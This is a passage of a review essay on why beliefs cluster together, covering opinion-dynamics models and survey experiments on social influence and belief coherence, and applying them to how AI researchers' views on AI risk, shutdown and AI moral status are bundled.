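The latte turned out to be a poor example of an arbitrary pairing. DellaPosta and colleagues had no data on who drinks lattes, so Mutz and Rao (2018), in *The Real Reason Liberals Drink Lattes*, used a 2014 national survey that asked roughly 1,000 coffee drinkers what they would order in a coffee shop. Sixteen per cent of liberals chose a latte, compared with 11 per cent of moderates and 9 per cent of conservatives.

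Mutz and Rao tested four possible explanations one at a time. Women, people with higher incomes and people with more Starbucks branches in their postal area all liked lattes more, but controlling for any one of these factors left the statistical effect of being liberal unchanged at 0.08. The fourth explanation was nationalism, which the survey measured with statements such as that American culture is superior to others. Controlling for it reduced the effect of being liberal to 0.01, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Mutz and Rao concluded that conservatives avoid lattes because the name sounds foreign, and that the stereotype of the latte liberal is about attitudes to globalization.

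That reading is reasonable, although the analysis with nationalism covered only 896 people instead of 1,059, and losing the others might account for part of the drop. DellaPosta and colleagues had anticipated this type of explanation, pointing out that a love of foreign things would not explain why liberals are drawn to home-grown mysticism. Attitudes to globalization may explain the correlation with coffee without explaining thousands of others.

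The result is still compatible with social influence. In surveys that Mutz and Rao cite, liberals were 7 percentage points more likely than conservatives to call globalization good for the United States in 2004, and 30 points more likely in 2017. Liberal principles did not change that much in 13 years. Party leaders and peers may have taught people which position on globalization their side held, and that learned attitude may then have led to a taste for foreign-sounding coffee.

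Researchers studying beliefs about AI risk should look for a third belief that explains a pairing before calling it arbitrary. If a survey found that people who worry about extinction also favour legal protection for AIs, they might have copied both views together from other people, or both views might stem from distrust of AI companies.

### Trust that depends on agreement

Unlike the agents in the latte simulation, who simply adopt opinions, the people in Weatherall and O'Connor's model want to know the truth and can run tests to find it. An example is a group of doctors who treat both migraine and insomnia. Each condition has an established drug that works half the time and a new drug that could be slightly better or slightly worse. Both new drugs are better, but the doctors do not know that. Each doctor starts with a random credence, or degree of confidence, in each new drug.

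In every round, each doctor treats each condition a fixed number of times with the drug that seems better for it. Doctors who choose the established drug learn nothing, since everyone already knows how well it works. Doctors who try the new one report their results to everyone. Each listener then decides how much to trust each report and adjusts the relevant credence. Weatherall and O'Connor ran 1,024 simulations for every combination of settings, continuing each one until opinions were stable.

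If the doctors believed every report, they would always end in agreement, usually on the truth. Weatherall and O'Connor instead made belief in a report depend on the distance d between the two doctors' opinions, counting both drugs:

d = √[(difference on migraine drug)² + (difference on insomnia drug)²]

credence in the report = 1 − d × m × (1 − p), or 0 if that is negative

Here p is the probability the listener assigned to the reported result beforehand, and m is the strength of mistrust. The listener works out what to believe if the result is real and if it is not, then averages the two, weighting them by the credence in the report. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed this method for learning from uncertain evidence.

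Suppose the new migraine drug works either 60 or 40 per cent of the time. A listener has a credence of 0.4 that it is the better drug for migraine, and 0.2 that the new insomnia drug is the better one for insomnia. A colleague whose credence in the migraine drug is 0.7 tries it on one patient and reports a success. The listener had put the probability of a success at 0.48. If the listener trusted the report completely, their credence in the migraine drug would rise from 0.40 to 0.50, and if they were sure the treatment had failed, it would fall to 0.31. With m set at 2, the listener's new credence depends on the colleague's credence in the insomnia drug.

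| Colleague's credence in the insomnia drug | Distance | Credence in the report | Listener's new credence in the migraine drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, the same as the listener's | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| 0.9 | 0.76 | 0.21 | 0.35 |

The same news about migraine makes the listener more confident in one case and less confident in the other, only because of an opinion about insomnia. As long as the credence in the report has not reached zero, the listener makes the change that complete trust would justify, multiplied by 1 − md. Complete trust would add 0.10. The multipliers here are 0.4 and about −0.5, so the listener's confidence rises by 0.04 in the first case and falls by about 0.05 in the second.

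A report therefore loses all its effect at a distance of 1/m. Beyond that distance, it moves the listener's belief away from what the report supports, which Weatherall and O'Connor call anti-updating. They also ran a version in which listeners ignore colleagues who are that far away.

### When factions form

With two questions, the greatest possible distance is √2, or about 1.41. If m is at most 1/√2, or about 0.71, everyone keeps some influence on everyone else, and the group eventually agrees. When agents formed both beliefs from scratch, agreement on the truth was by far the most common result at low m. As m increased, groups more often split over one question, and at high m they almost always split over both.

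At every setting Weatherall and O'Connor tried, when the agents split over both questions, their beliefs correlated more strongly than in comparison runs where they judged trust separately for each question. With three questions, the extra correlation was usually smaller but still substantial at some levels of mistrust. Judging each other on more questions also makes a split easier, because it increases the possible distance between agents. By the same formula, agents who judged each other on four questions could stop listening to some colleagues once m exceeded 0.5.

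The correlation was strongest at intermediate levels of mistrust. When mistrust (m) was very high, agents listened only to those who agreed with them about nearly everything, so all four combinations of the two beliefs could survive as separate factions. The overall correlation then fell, even though the factions distrusted one another. A survey that measured only correlations would fail to detect most of this division.

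Weatherall and O'Connor also started some groups with half the agents certain that the first new drug was better and half certain that it was not. Opinions on the second drug tended to divide along the same line. Since the agents never changed their minds about the first drug, their belief about it could equally stand for a fixed identity, such as membership in a party or a professional camp. Which half adopted which view of the second drug varied from run to run. Macy and colleagues later tested whether groups of real people show the same unpredictability by letting them form opinions in parallel "worlds".

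Trust can align people's beliefs in cases that ideology and tribal loyalty don't cover. An ideology can only connect beliefs about subjects it addresses. Loyalty can make people repeat their side's slogans, but it gives them little reason to agree on a narrow technical point that nobody treats as a sign of membership. People also rely on others for answers to technical questions, and they tend to ask those they already trust. Many disputed questions about AI are of this kind, such as whether tests on today's models are good evidence about future ones.

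### Whether such mistrust is reasonable

Weatherall and O'Connor defend the rule of thumb their agents follow, and say it would be irresponsible for scientists to give known quacks the same weight as everyone else. People seem to behave somewhat like the agents. Weatherall and O'Connor cite an experiment by Joseph Marks and colleagues in which participants were less willing to trust people with good records on a non-political task if they believed those people did not share their politics.

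Within the model, though, mistrust is a mistake. Every agent reports honest and unbiased results, so the more the agents distrust one another, the fewer true beliefs they end up with. Mistrust hurts agents with false beliefs most, because they have stopped trying the better drug and ignore the agents still collecting evidence about it. As mistrust grew, the share of agents with false beliefs in divided groups approached one half. Only very mild mistrust helped slightly, probably because it stopped the agents from settling too soon on a wrong answer.

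The agents make this mistake because their trust in each other doesn't match how trustworthy they are. If some of them were lying for profit, some mistrust would protect the rest, as in other models of industrial propaganda. Anti-updating, where a listener takes a colleague's reported success as evidence of failure, is harder to defend. It treats the colleague as reliably wrong, like Freeborn's backwards barometer, and a disagreement about insomnia gives the listener little reason to do that.

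Weatherall and O'Connor note that people might trust anyone who agrees with them on at least one question, rather than adding up all the disagreements. Discussing more questions would then give people more chances to find common ground. For example, a safety researcher and an ethics researcher who disagree about extinction might trust each other because they agree about company secrecy.

Other modellers have found that mistrust is not enough to align unrelated beliefs. *Scientists ran a simulation on political polarization* (Schweighofer, 2024) describes simulated societies with random opinions on several unconnected issues. When agents only compromised with others or rejected them, they either reached a consensus or remained scattered. Their opinions aligned along a single left-right dimension only when agents came to like those they agreed with and dislike those they disagreed with, then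 moved their opinions toward those they liked and away from those they disliked. Agents stayed near the middle of that dimension when the link between disagreement and dislike was weak, and split into two hostile camps when it was strong.

Schweighofer's result is compatible with Weatherall and O'Connor's, since the agents follow different rules and only the doctors have evidence to learn from. But it shows that the idea that people listen to similar people is too vague to predict whether beliefs will bundle. That depends on how people respond to someone they disagree with, which is an empirical question.

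### Topics that share arguments

Social influence and internal coherence can also work together. *Emergence of polarized ideological opinions in multidimensional topic spaces* (Baumann, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues, 2020) models opinions on overlapping topics, where some of the same arguments bear on more than one topic. Its example is the rights of transgender people and same-sex couples.

Each agent's opinion on a topic is a number, with the sign showing which side the agent takes and the size showing how strongly. Opinions fade over time unless other people reinforce them. Agents mostly contact those with similar opinions, and contacts on the same side make each other more extreme. For two topics, u and v, an agent's opinion on u changes at the rate

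−x(u) + K × Σ tanh(α × [y(u) + c × y(v)])

where x is the agent's own opinion, y is a contact's opinion and the sum runs over current contacts. K is the strength of social influence, α is how controversial the topics are, and tanh is a curve that levels off, so that even an extremist has only limited influence. The overlap c is zero for unrelated topics. If it is positive, a contact's view of v also affects the agent's view of u.

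In simulations with 1,000 agents, strong influence and strong homophily, three patterns appeared.

| Controversy (α) | Overlap (c) | Result | Correlation between opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | Consensus | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0 | Four groups, one for each combination | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.71 | Two groups, each consistent across both topics | About 1 |

Homophily split the population in both controversial cases, but it aligned the opinions only when the topics overlapped. This differs from the latte simulation, where opinions aligned without any connection between topics. The result is closer to Weatherall and O'Connor's results at high mistrust, when all four combinations survive.

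In a simplified mathematical version of the model, even a tiny overlap may align the opinions when consensus has just broken down. Overlap also makes consensus more fragile, because the level of controversy needed to break it is proportional to 1/(1 + c), where c is the overlap. Raising the overlap from zero to 0.71 lowers that level by about 41 per cent. More frequent contact also lowers that level, so a small field whose members argue with each other every day should divide over milder disagreements than the general public.

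Baumann and colleagues also showed how two unrelated topics can align through a third. When topics u and v each overlapped with topic z but not with each other, opinions on u and v became almost perfectly correlated. A researcher who surveyed only u and v would see a strong correlation for no apparent reason. The latte example is similar, with globalization as the third topic.

Baumann and colleagues compared their results with answers to the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters, and found pairs of questions that resembled each of the three patterns. But their example of an aligned pair had a correlation of 0.44, far below the near-perfect correlation in the simulation. They also did not measure how much the survey topics overlapped, so the comparison cannot show that overlap caused the patterns.

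More recent models change who can influence whom. In *Ideological polarization in static networks* (Di Ciocco, Pérez-Martínez and colleagues, 2025), each of 10,000 agents had a fixed set of about ten contacts and gave more weight to those it agreed with. Fixed contacts are a better description of colleagues, whom people cannot easily replace. The same three patterns appeared, along with a fourth in which the population agreed on one topic and split over the other. This fourth pattern was common when homophily was moderate and the topics were unrelated, and it lasted a long time without being fully stable. In the AI debate, LeCun and Yampolskiy similarly agree that human extinction would be unacceptable but disagree about how likely it is.

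*When minor issues matter* (2026) drops the assumption that all issues count equally and gives each issue its own weight, which affects both how much people are drawn to one another and how likely they are to change their minds. *Low-dimensional Dynamics of the Social Compass Model* (2026) starts with polarized populations whose opinions on two topics are either correlated or uncorrelated, and works out when they will reach a consensus and when they will stay divided.

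These models all assume some of what they are meant to explain. The review *Opinion dynamics* (2025) notes that any model with several issues needs an assumption about how opinions on one issue influence opinions on another. In some models that assumption is a correlation between demographic traits, and in Baumann and colleagues' model it is the overlap between issues. Weatherall and O'Connor assume no connection between the questions, but they do assume that people judge one another on all of them at once.

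### Deferring to someone else's logic

*Network science on belief system dynamics under logic constraints* (Friedkin, Proskurnikov and colleagues, 2016) combines the two explanations more directly. In its model, people repeatedly average the opinions of those they listen to, then adjust the result to fit the logical connections they accept between statements. They may also stay partly attached to their original opinions.

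Friedkin and colleagues modeled the American debate before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In a speech to the United Nations, Secretary of State Colin Powell connected three claims: that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction, that these weapons were a real danger, and that a preemptive invasion would be just. The simulated population started out nearly certain that the weapons existed, unsure about the danger, and doubtful that an invasion would be just. When people treated the claims as logically unrelated, they reached a separate consensus on each and continued to reject the invasion. When they accepted that the other two claims followed from the weapons claim, they became confident of all three.

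The same connection works in reverse. When no weapons turned up, confidence in all three claims should have collapsed, and polls found that most Americans came to think the war rested on incorrect assumptions. This is dynamic constraint across a population. A shared logic can also divide people. If some firmly accept the central claim and others firmly reject it, they will form two factions that disagree about everything that follows from it.

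People who never change their minds can bring others round to their view even without better evidence. In another simulation, a group of sceptics always gave each of the three claims a probability of 0.1. Everyone else was open to influence, and most were initially sure about the weapons, but they eventually came down to 0.1 on all three claims.

The most useful case for understanding beliefs about AI risk is a simulated group of six policymakers. All six begin at least 84 per cent sure that the weapons exist and at most 16 per cent sure that an invasion would be just. Three think that the weapons would justify an invasion, while the other three see no such connection. All six listen mainly to one of the three who see the connection. They soon reach a consensus and, according to the model's equation, all six end up about 94 per cent sure that an invasion would be just.

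Half of this group therefore hold the belief for a reason, and the other half defer to someone who has one. Both halves would give the same answers to a survey, but an experiment could tell them apart. If someone privately persuaded a deferential member that there were no weapons, that person's view of the invasion would not change directly, because it was never based on the weapons. If someone persuaded the leader, everyone's view of the invasion would eventually change.

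AI risk communities could easily work this way, as Converse thought politics did. There would then be good reasons for the bundle, but most people who hold it would not be relying on them.

### What to expect for AI risk

Models based on trust alone do not easily explain why AI researchers' views on moral patients barely correlate with their other views. Weatherall and O'Connor's formula treats every question alike. If it described these researchers, their views on moral patients should have aligned with the rest about as strongly as their views on the off switch did, but Field found that they did not. Baumann and colleagues' model fits better, because arguments about an AI's goals bear on shutdown but hardly on welfare.

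The trust models could still be right if researchers seldom exchange evidence about AI welfare, because people cannot adopt a view they never hear. Someone who picked colleagues entirely for their views on catastrophe would still hear about welfare from them and gradually come to agree with them about it, so it would not be enough for welfare to be unimportant when people decide whom to trust.

Trust can also produce the spillover between beliefs that seems to be a mark of internal coherence. Suppose two camps sit at 0 and 1 on both of two unrelated questions, and a message moves someone who was at 0.9 on both down to 0.1 on one of them. That person is now equally far from the two camps and will trust their reports equally. Over the following months, the person's other belief may also start to move, although the message did not address it. Spillover within minutes of a message is therefore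 better evidence of coherence than spillover that takes a year.

If beliefs became bundled because social influence amplified a weak initial reason, separate communities should arrive at similar combinations of beliefs, but the correlations should be stronger in close-knit communities. The number of factions is less informative, because either high mistrust or the coherent reasoning of Freeborn's agents can produce four.

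The quantities that drive these models would be hard to measure in AI research. To estimate m, someone would have to show researchers the same result under the names of different colleagues and record how much each version changed their minds. To estimate overlap, independent judges would have to decide which arguments bear on which questions without knowing who holds which beliefs, since otherwise the estimate would only reflect the correlation between those beliefs.

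It is also uncertain how much of the AI debate consists of the kind of evidence the doctors exchange. A doctor who hears of a success in another clinic can only believe or doubt the report. A researcher who distrusts Yampolskiy can still examine his argument that permanent control would need flawless software, and rerun many published tests of current models. Mistrust should matter more for private information, such as what a company's unreleased systems can do, and for judgments that nobody can check yet, such as how soon AGI will arrive.

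## Experiments on whether groups decide which beliefs go together

In the latte simulation, chance determines which unrelated opinions end up together. History happens only once, so nobody can rerun it to check this, but experimenters can start several groups from the same point and see whether they form the same bundles. Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019) did this in *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization* with 4,581 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans.

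### Parallel worlds

Macy and colleagues wrote 20 statements about issues that might become controversial, such as robot lawyers, licences for jurors and a ban on cryptocurrencies. They tested the statements beforehand to find ones on which people had few settled opinions, although people had some on every statement.

In each of two experiments, the researchers randomly divided people among ten separate "worlds" of about 230 participants each. In eight worlds, each person saw which party's members had so far been more likely to agree with a statement. The text was blue if Democrats had been more likely to agree, red if Republicans had, and purple if the two were equally likely. The person then agreed or disagreed, and that answer counted towards what the next person saw. In the other two worlds, nobody saw how others had answered. Because assignment was random, worlds of the same kind differed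 only by chance, including who happened to answer first.

The first experiment looked like an ordinary opinion survey and had 2,271 participants. Among those who could see how the parties leaned, 62 per cent of answers matched the majority of earlier participants from the same party, compared with 51 per cent among those who could not. Seeing how the parties leaned also more than doubled the average partisan gap, the difference between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who agreed with a statement. The gap rose from 0.10 to 0.29 among strong party supporters and from 0.08 to 0.21 among weaker ones.

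### Different bundles from the same start

In one influence world, most Democrats agreed with a statement on student character and Republicans opposed it, but the parties took the opposite sides in four others. In one of the influence worlds, most Republicans agreed with the statements on great books, obedience and gas engines, and most Democrats disagreed. Democrats there favoured the statements on robot lawyers, licensed jurors and group loyalty, which Republicans opposed. An observer who saw only that world could easily explain the Republican set as respect for tradition, without seeing that the parties could switch sides on a statement from one world to another.

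Macy and colleagues report that the sides reversed between worlds on 13 of the 20 issues. When they compared the influence worlds two at a time, the party more likely to agree differed in 49 per cent of cases, about what chance would produce. The figure of 13 probably leaves out small reversals. If seven issues had never changed sides, the average could not have reached 49 per cent, because at most 16 of the 28 pairs among eight worlds can disagree about an issue. Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the data in *The marginal majority effect*. They found that on 19 of the 20 issues, the party less likely to agree without influence became the more likely to agree in at least one world.

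Issues also became correlated with each other. Of the 190 pairs, 129 had a statistically significant correlation in at least one influence world. At the strict threshold the researchers used, chance should have produced only one or two such results. Yet the correlations in one world explained, on average, 3 per cent of the variation in another's. In one world, for example, people who wanted to ban cryptocurrencies were less likely to think that life would be better in 100 years (a correlation of −0.23), but in another they were more likely to think so (0.20).

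These bundles were loose. Suppose each party makes up half the population, half of all people agree with each of two statements, and only party connects the answers. The correlation between the statements then equals the product of their partisan gaps, where a gap is the difference between the shares of each party that agree. Two gaps of 0.5 give a correlation of 0.25, and two gaps of 0.25, which is closer to the average in the survey, give only about 0.06. People who copy their party's lean on each issue separately can create a bundle this way, but a tight bundle requires very large gaps.

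### How much the issues themselves mattered

If an issue's content determines which party supports it, the partisan gaps in the worlds without influence should predict the gaps in the worlds with influence. Macy and colleagues report two different correlations between these gaps in the survey: 0.18 in one passage and a graph, and 0.43 in a later passage. Since 0.43 squared is 0.185, the smaller number may be the share of variation explained, mislabeled as a correlation. The graph shows a fitted curve, for which researchers usually report that share.

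The arithmetic fits, but another result suggests the opposite. If the gaps follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.43 implies that two influence worlds should disagree about the more supportive party in about 44 per cent of cases. A correlation of 0.18 implies 49 per cent, the figure Macy and colleagues observed. The paper does not explain the discrepancy.

The first few people to answer mattered more than the content of the issue. The partisan gap among the first ten participants correlated at 0.67 with the gap among later participants, so it explained about 45 per cent of the variation. The content of the issue explained 18 per cent or 3 per cent, depending on the reading. SciTechDaily quoted Macy as saying that the two parties could just as easily have switched sides. That is roughly true of these 20 issues, which the researchers chose because few people cared about them. Macy and colleagues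 accept that strong religious and ideological commitments shape opinions on matters such as reproductive rights.

### How a small early lead survives

An early lead doesn't always last. Gelastopoulos and colleagues reanalysed another experiment, in which people chose between two paintings, songs or other items and could see how many earlier participants had picked each one. Even when the less attractive item started with a false lead of about 110 choices to 10, it fell behind on all seven questions.

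Gelastopoulos and colleagues explain the difference with two quantities. The first, d, is how much more often people choose the better option than the worse one when both are equally popular. The second, the marginal majority effect M, is the jump in the probability of choosing an option when it goes from slightly less popular than the other to slightly more popular. If M is greater than d, the worse option can stay more popular permanently.

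Suppose, for instance, that d is 0.1 and M is 0.2. When the options are level, 45 per cent of people choose the worse one. Once it is slightly ahead, 55 per cent do, so a lead of 51 to 49 tends to grow. The probability that the worse option ends up permanently ahead is at least

2(M − d)(1 − d) ÷ [(1 − d)(1 − d + M) + 2M]

which is about 13 per cent in this case. Across three sets of experiments, an inferior option finished ahead in at least one trial for 28 of the 29 questions where M exceeded d, but for only 5 of the 26 where it did not.

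Macy and colleagues deliberately made M large by telling participants only which party was ahead. A lead of one percentage point looked the same as a lead of forty, so dissenters could not weaken the signal gradually. They defend this design as realistic because people usually know which party backs a policy without knowing by how much. The same is often true of AI risk. A newspaper reader may know that safety researchers favour slower development, but not that some of them disagree. People who work in the field know more about the range of their colleagues' views, so an arbitrary early lead should be less likely to last among them.

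### When people considered reasons first

The second experiment was a prediction game with 2,310 participants, the same 20 issues and the same coloured text. After seeing which party was ahead, people had to pick the most plausible explanation for their party's position from ideology, history or popularity. Then, for a chance to win $100, they predicted which party was more likely to agree in a separate survey. They gave their own opinion only after making this prediction.

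Macy and colleagues expected these tasks to strengthen influence by making people pay more attention to what others had said, but influence became weaker. Participants in the influence worlds went against the lean they had just seen in 38 per cent of their predictions, and 88 per cent of participants did so at least once. Their opinions then followed their own predictions rather than the displayed lean.

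| What predicted the partisan gap in the influence worlds | Opinion survey | Prediction game |
|---|---|---|
| Partisan gap in the worlds without influence | 0.43 (or 0.18) | 0.69 |
| Partisan gap among the first ten participants | 0.67 | 0.42 |

The researchers' explanation is that thinking about why a party might hold a view turned people's attention to the content of the issue. If so, luck should have less influence on which beliefs go together among people who habitually ask for reasons, as experts on AI risk do.

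Participants considered why their party would hold a position, guessed what the position was, and then tended to adopt it, without considering whether the statements were true. This is still social influence, but people followed their guess about the group's opinion rather than its reported opinion. Experts could do the same. A safety researcher who knows the field well can guess what colleagues will think of a new proposal before any of them comments.

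The comparison between the experiments is also limited because the game differed from the survey in several ways, including the prize and the number of issues each person saw (15 instead of 20). Influence may have weakened because of one of these differences rather than because people considered reasons.

### Knowing a norm and following it

People can follow their idea of a group only if they know what the group expects. Someone whose opinions don't fit the usual bundle may not know what the group expects, or may know and disagree. Groenendyk, Kimbrough and Pickup distinguished these cases in *How Norms Shape the Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, using a survey of 497 liberals and 464 conservatives in the United States.

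The researchers asked liberals how much other liberals would approve of their voting for a candidate with a given position, and asked conservatives the equivalent question. Half of the respondents played this as a coordination game, in which they earned $2 if their answer on a randomly chosen issue matched the most common answer from their own side. Their best strategy was therefore to report what everyone else would recognise as the group's expectation, rather than their personal view or what they wished their side thought. The researchers counted an expectation as a norm when a majority of the group agreed on whether the group would approve or disapprove.

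Most of the 16 issues had a norm, but some that look partisan did not. Conservatives had no agreed expectation about spending on health care or childcare, and liberals had none about legalising prostitution. Both groups expected approval for more spending on education and on fighting crime. A researcher who had assumed that liberals and conservatives hold opposite norms would have recorded some people as inconsistent with norms their group did not have.

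People's beliefs about their group's norms were more tightly bundled than their own opinions. A single left-right dimension accounted for 52 per cent of the variation in what people thought their side expected, but 37 per cent of the variation in what they personally preferred. Almost everyone departed from their group's norm on at least one issue. Liberals knew the norm and disagreed with it in 37 per cent of their departures, and conservatives did so in 39 per cent of theirs.

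Better-educated and politically better-informed people were more likely to know a norm, but no less likely to defy one knowingly. People who identified most strongly as liberal or conservative were 35 percentage points more likely to hold the expected view than those who identified most weakly. They were less likely to defy a norm knowingly, which accounted for 30 of those points. This is only a correlation, and it could reflect selection, with people identifying strongly with a group because they already agree with it.

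Groenendyk and colleagues randomly assigned half of the respondents to answer questions about norms before giving their own opinions, and the other half to answer them afterwards. They measured the average distance between each person's opinions and what that person thought the group expected, on a scale from 0 to 10. Answering the norm questions first reduced this distance by 0.28 points among liberals and 0.22 among conservatives, or 29 and 23 per cent of a standard deviation.

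These shifts are small on a ten-point scale, but the intervention was slight too. The experiment gave respondents no new information, named no politician and did not use the reprimands for inconsistency that Coppock and Green tested. The comparison group already had some idea of what their side expected, so the experiment measures only the effect of a reminder. In a replication that offered five specific positions on gay rights and on immigration, the reminder made people 10 to 16 percentage points less likely to depart from the position they thought most common on their side. The weakest of these results, for conservatives on gay rights, was not statistically significant at the usual level.

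Groenendyk and colleagues describe their design as a counterpart to McGuire's experiment with the scattered syllogisms, except that it drew people's attention to their group instead of to logic. Thinking about either one can therefore link people's beliefs more closely. The two results are not directly comparable, because McGuire's students changed over a week and Groenendyk's respondents changed within a few minutes.

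The question-order effect may reflect persuasion as well as conformity pressure. Someone who thinks about what other liberals expect may also remember the arguments liberals give, and find them convincing again. As a check, Groenendyk and colleagues asked people who were neither liberal nor conservative about one group's norms, and the order of the questions made no significant difference. That rules out the possibility that people were simply repeating their previous answer. It doesn't rule out persuasion, because people outside a group are also less likely to find its arguments persuasive. People may also have changed what they were willing to report in the survey rather than what they believed.

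The coordination game could help explain why AI experts' views on moral patients barely correlated with their other views in Field's survey. If researchers paid to match their colleagues' answers could not agree on what their camp expects, they would have no shared view to conform to, and the weak correlation would be little evidence against social influence. It would be much better evidence if they agreed on what their camp expects but their own views on moral patients were still unrelated to their other views.

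### Messages that mix two issues

Macy and colleagues showed people what their party thought, and Groenendyk and colleagues reminded them of it. *Disagreement Spillovers* (Bonomi, 2026) used experiments with about 6,500 American adults to test whether an opinion on one subject can change how people respond to an argument on another.

In the main experiment, people first stated their view on abortion. Most then read a short political message for or against the United States joining the CPTPP, a trade agreement among Pacific countries. Some read the message alone, while others read it with a strongly worded statement from the same speaker for or against abortion rights. A comparison group read nothing. Support for joining changed as follows, in percentage points, compared with that group.

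| Trade message | Alone | With an abortion stance the reader shared | With an abortion stance the reader rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| For joining | +2 | +4 | −11 |
| Against joining | −48 | −48 | −28 |

Disagreement about abortion made the trade argument much less persuasive. The argument against joining lost about two fifths of its effect, and the argument for joining left people less supportive than if they had read nothing. Agreement about abortion did not significantly change the effect of either argument.

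In one variation, the message described the speaker as belonging to no party. The effect was still 11 points, so people were not just guessing the speaker's party from the view on abortion. The effect disappeared when people read the same two passages but learned that they came from different speakers, so reading about abortion was not enough to change people's views on trade. In another experiment, people who opposed a ban on adoption by transgender people were 8 points less likely to support a tax reform when its advocate also called for the ban.

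This resembles the mistrust between Weatherall and O'Connor's doctors, and the backfiring argument resembles their anti-updating. But the lack of any benefit from agreement doesn't fit. If people respond to a speaker according to how much they trust that speaker, their response to an unknown one should be an average of how they would respond to someone who shares their view on abortion and someone who doesn't:

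response to unknown speaker = λ × (response if the speaker agrees) + (1 − λ) × (response if the speaker disagrees)

where λ is the probability that the speaker agrees. If learning of disagreement lowers the response, learning of agreement must raise it. When Bonomi asked people to guess, about 40 per cent of those who did so thought that the author of a plain message in favour of joining disagreed with them about abortion. Setting λ at 0.6 and using the 13 points lost through disagreement, agreement should have raised support by about 8.5 points. The observed rise was 2.4, with a margin of error of about 4.5.

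About 84 per cent of the people Bonomi asked before any message already supported joining, so a ceiling effect may have hidden some of the benefit for this argument. That cannot explain the result for the argument against joining, because there were plenty of supporters to persuade. By the same calculation, agreement should have strengthened that argument by about 13 points, but the measured difference was less than one point.

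Bonomi suggests that people were distancing themselves from an opposing group instead. On this account, a clash over a moral issue makes people more conscious of their own side, and the speaker's view on trade starts to look like something the other side believes. Agreement has no such effect because it produces no clash. This is plausible, but Bonomi fitted the model to results that were already known and did not measure how strongly people identified with a side. More complicated explanations based on trust could also account for the asymmetry.

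Weatherall and O'Connor's formula also gives every question the same weight. Bonomi found little sign that disagreement about trade or taxes changed people's views on abortion or adoption, and concludes that the effect runs only from moral issues to economic ones. The evidence for this one-way pattern is weaker than for the main result. Only 131 people in the relevant part of the trade experiment opposed joining, and the estimate for them has a margin of error of about 18 points, so the experiment could have missed an effect as large as the one in the other direction. The tax experiment had 389 such people and also found no significant effect.

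Beliefs can become bundled even if agreeing with someone never makes them more persuasive, as long as people reject what they hear from those they disagree with. Their own side's arguments then face less competition. In AI risk, views on how fast to build AGI depend most on values, so disagreement about them is more likely to cause this rejection than disagreement about the off switch. A researcher who presents evidence about the off switch together with a call to halt development may lose readers who oppose a halt without persuading any more of those who want one.

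### From voters to AI researchers

All three sets of experiments used identities that Americans have had years to develop. Macy and colleagues strengthened these identities by reminding participants of their party at the start of each question. The AI safety and ethics communities are younger and overlap more than the parties, and some researchers belong to neither. In Groenendyk and colleagues' survey, question order made no significant difference to people without a political identity, so the effect in AI research should depend on how strongly researchers identify with a camp.

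Participants also had little at stake. They lost nothing by holding a mistaken view of robot lawyers, and the cash rewards were for guessing what a group thought, not for being right. People whose work depends on whether a view is correct have more reason to check the evidence, but also more reason to conform, because their colleagues, unlike anonymous survey participants, can affect their careers. Macy and colleagues deliberately left out conversation, news coverage and campaigns, and they expect influence would have been much stronger if participants could have talked to each other.

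Expertise should reduce social influence more on some questions than on others. Gelastopoulos and colleagues found that, among trivia questions, a narrow majority swayed people most on geometry problems, which many could not solve, and less on visual puzzles, which needed no special knowledge. If the same pattern holds for AI researchers, they should follow the majority more on when AGI will arrive than on how current models behave in shutdown tests.

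Because the parallel worlds used new issues, they are a better model of how a bundle begins than of why it lasts. Researchers have argued for many years about whether people could switch off a dangerous AI, so if the camps had first divided on this by chance, the division would have had to survive all those arguments. Whether AIs could be moral patients is more like Macy and colleagues' unfamiliar statements. If social influence creates bundles, and prominent members of the two camps took opposite sides on this question, their followers should soon divide the same way, whichever side each camp had chosen.

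## Experiments on whether changing one belief changes others

The experiments on group influence changed what people knew or remembered about their own side. To test internal coherence, researchers instead give randomly chosen people information about one belief, but none about their side, and see whether their other beliefs change too. Converse called this linked change "dynamic constraint", but he had no experiments that measured it.

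### What the design can show

Coppock and Green worked out what such an experiment can establish. They treat a person's belief system as unobservable, and it may or may not pass a change from one opinion to another, an effect called dynamic constraint. Under their assumptions, the information, the belief system and the two opinions could affect each other in 32 ways. Only three of these fit a result in which the targeted opinion changes and the other does not, and the belief system does not pass the change on in any of the three. If both opinions change, the result is ambiguous, because the information may have affected each directly. The design is therefore better at ruling out dynamic constraint than at proving it.

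### Newspaper articles

In Coppock and Green's main experiment, each participant read one of four published opinion articles, or none. The articles argued for libertarian positions on transport funding, a flat income tax, health care for veterans and the regulation of Wall Street. Everyone then answered four questions on each subject. All four articles criticised government waste or interference, so a reader who drew a general lesson from one should have become more libertarian on the other three subjects.

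Coppock and Green ran the experiment with 3,001 workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and 2,524 people recruited through the survey supplier Lucid. They also recruited 2,181 "elites" from mailing lists of congressional staff, journalists, political professionals and financial workers. The table gives average effects in standard deviations.

| Sample | Correlation between answers on different subjects | Effect on the article's own subject | Effect on other subjects | Spillover as a share of the direct effect (95% interval) |
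|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.004 | 0.8% (−8.1 to 8.7) |
| Lucid | 0.00 | 0.245 | −0.02 | −9.4% (−24 to 5) |
| Elites | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 6.4% (−25.7 to 26.2) |

The articles significantly changed opinions on their own subjects in 39 of 48 comparisons, but opinions on other subjects in only nine of 144. Chance alone should produce about seven significant results out of 144, and none of the nine survived a correction for the number of tests. After a month, the direct effects had faded somewhat but were still detectable, and opinions on the other subjects had not changed.

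Across the three samples, the average spillover was −1.7 per cent of the direct effect, with an interval from −8 to 6 per cent. *Errata*, a later note of corrections, identifies the published average of 1.4 per cent as a mistake, but the conclusion is the same with either figure. The only sizeable positive estimate comes from the elite sample, which has little weight in the average because it is the least precise.

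The result is less decisive for experts than for the public. In the two public samples, opinions on different subjects barely correlated, so there was almost no bundle to explain. The elites resemble AI researchers more closely, and their opinions were modestly bundled, but the interval around their estimate is so wide that a quarter of each change could have spread to other subjects without the experiment detecting it.

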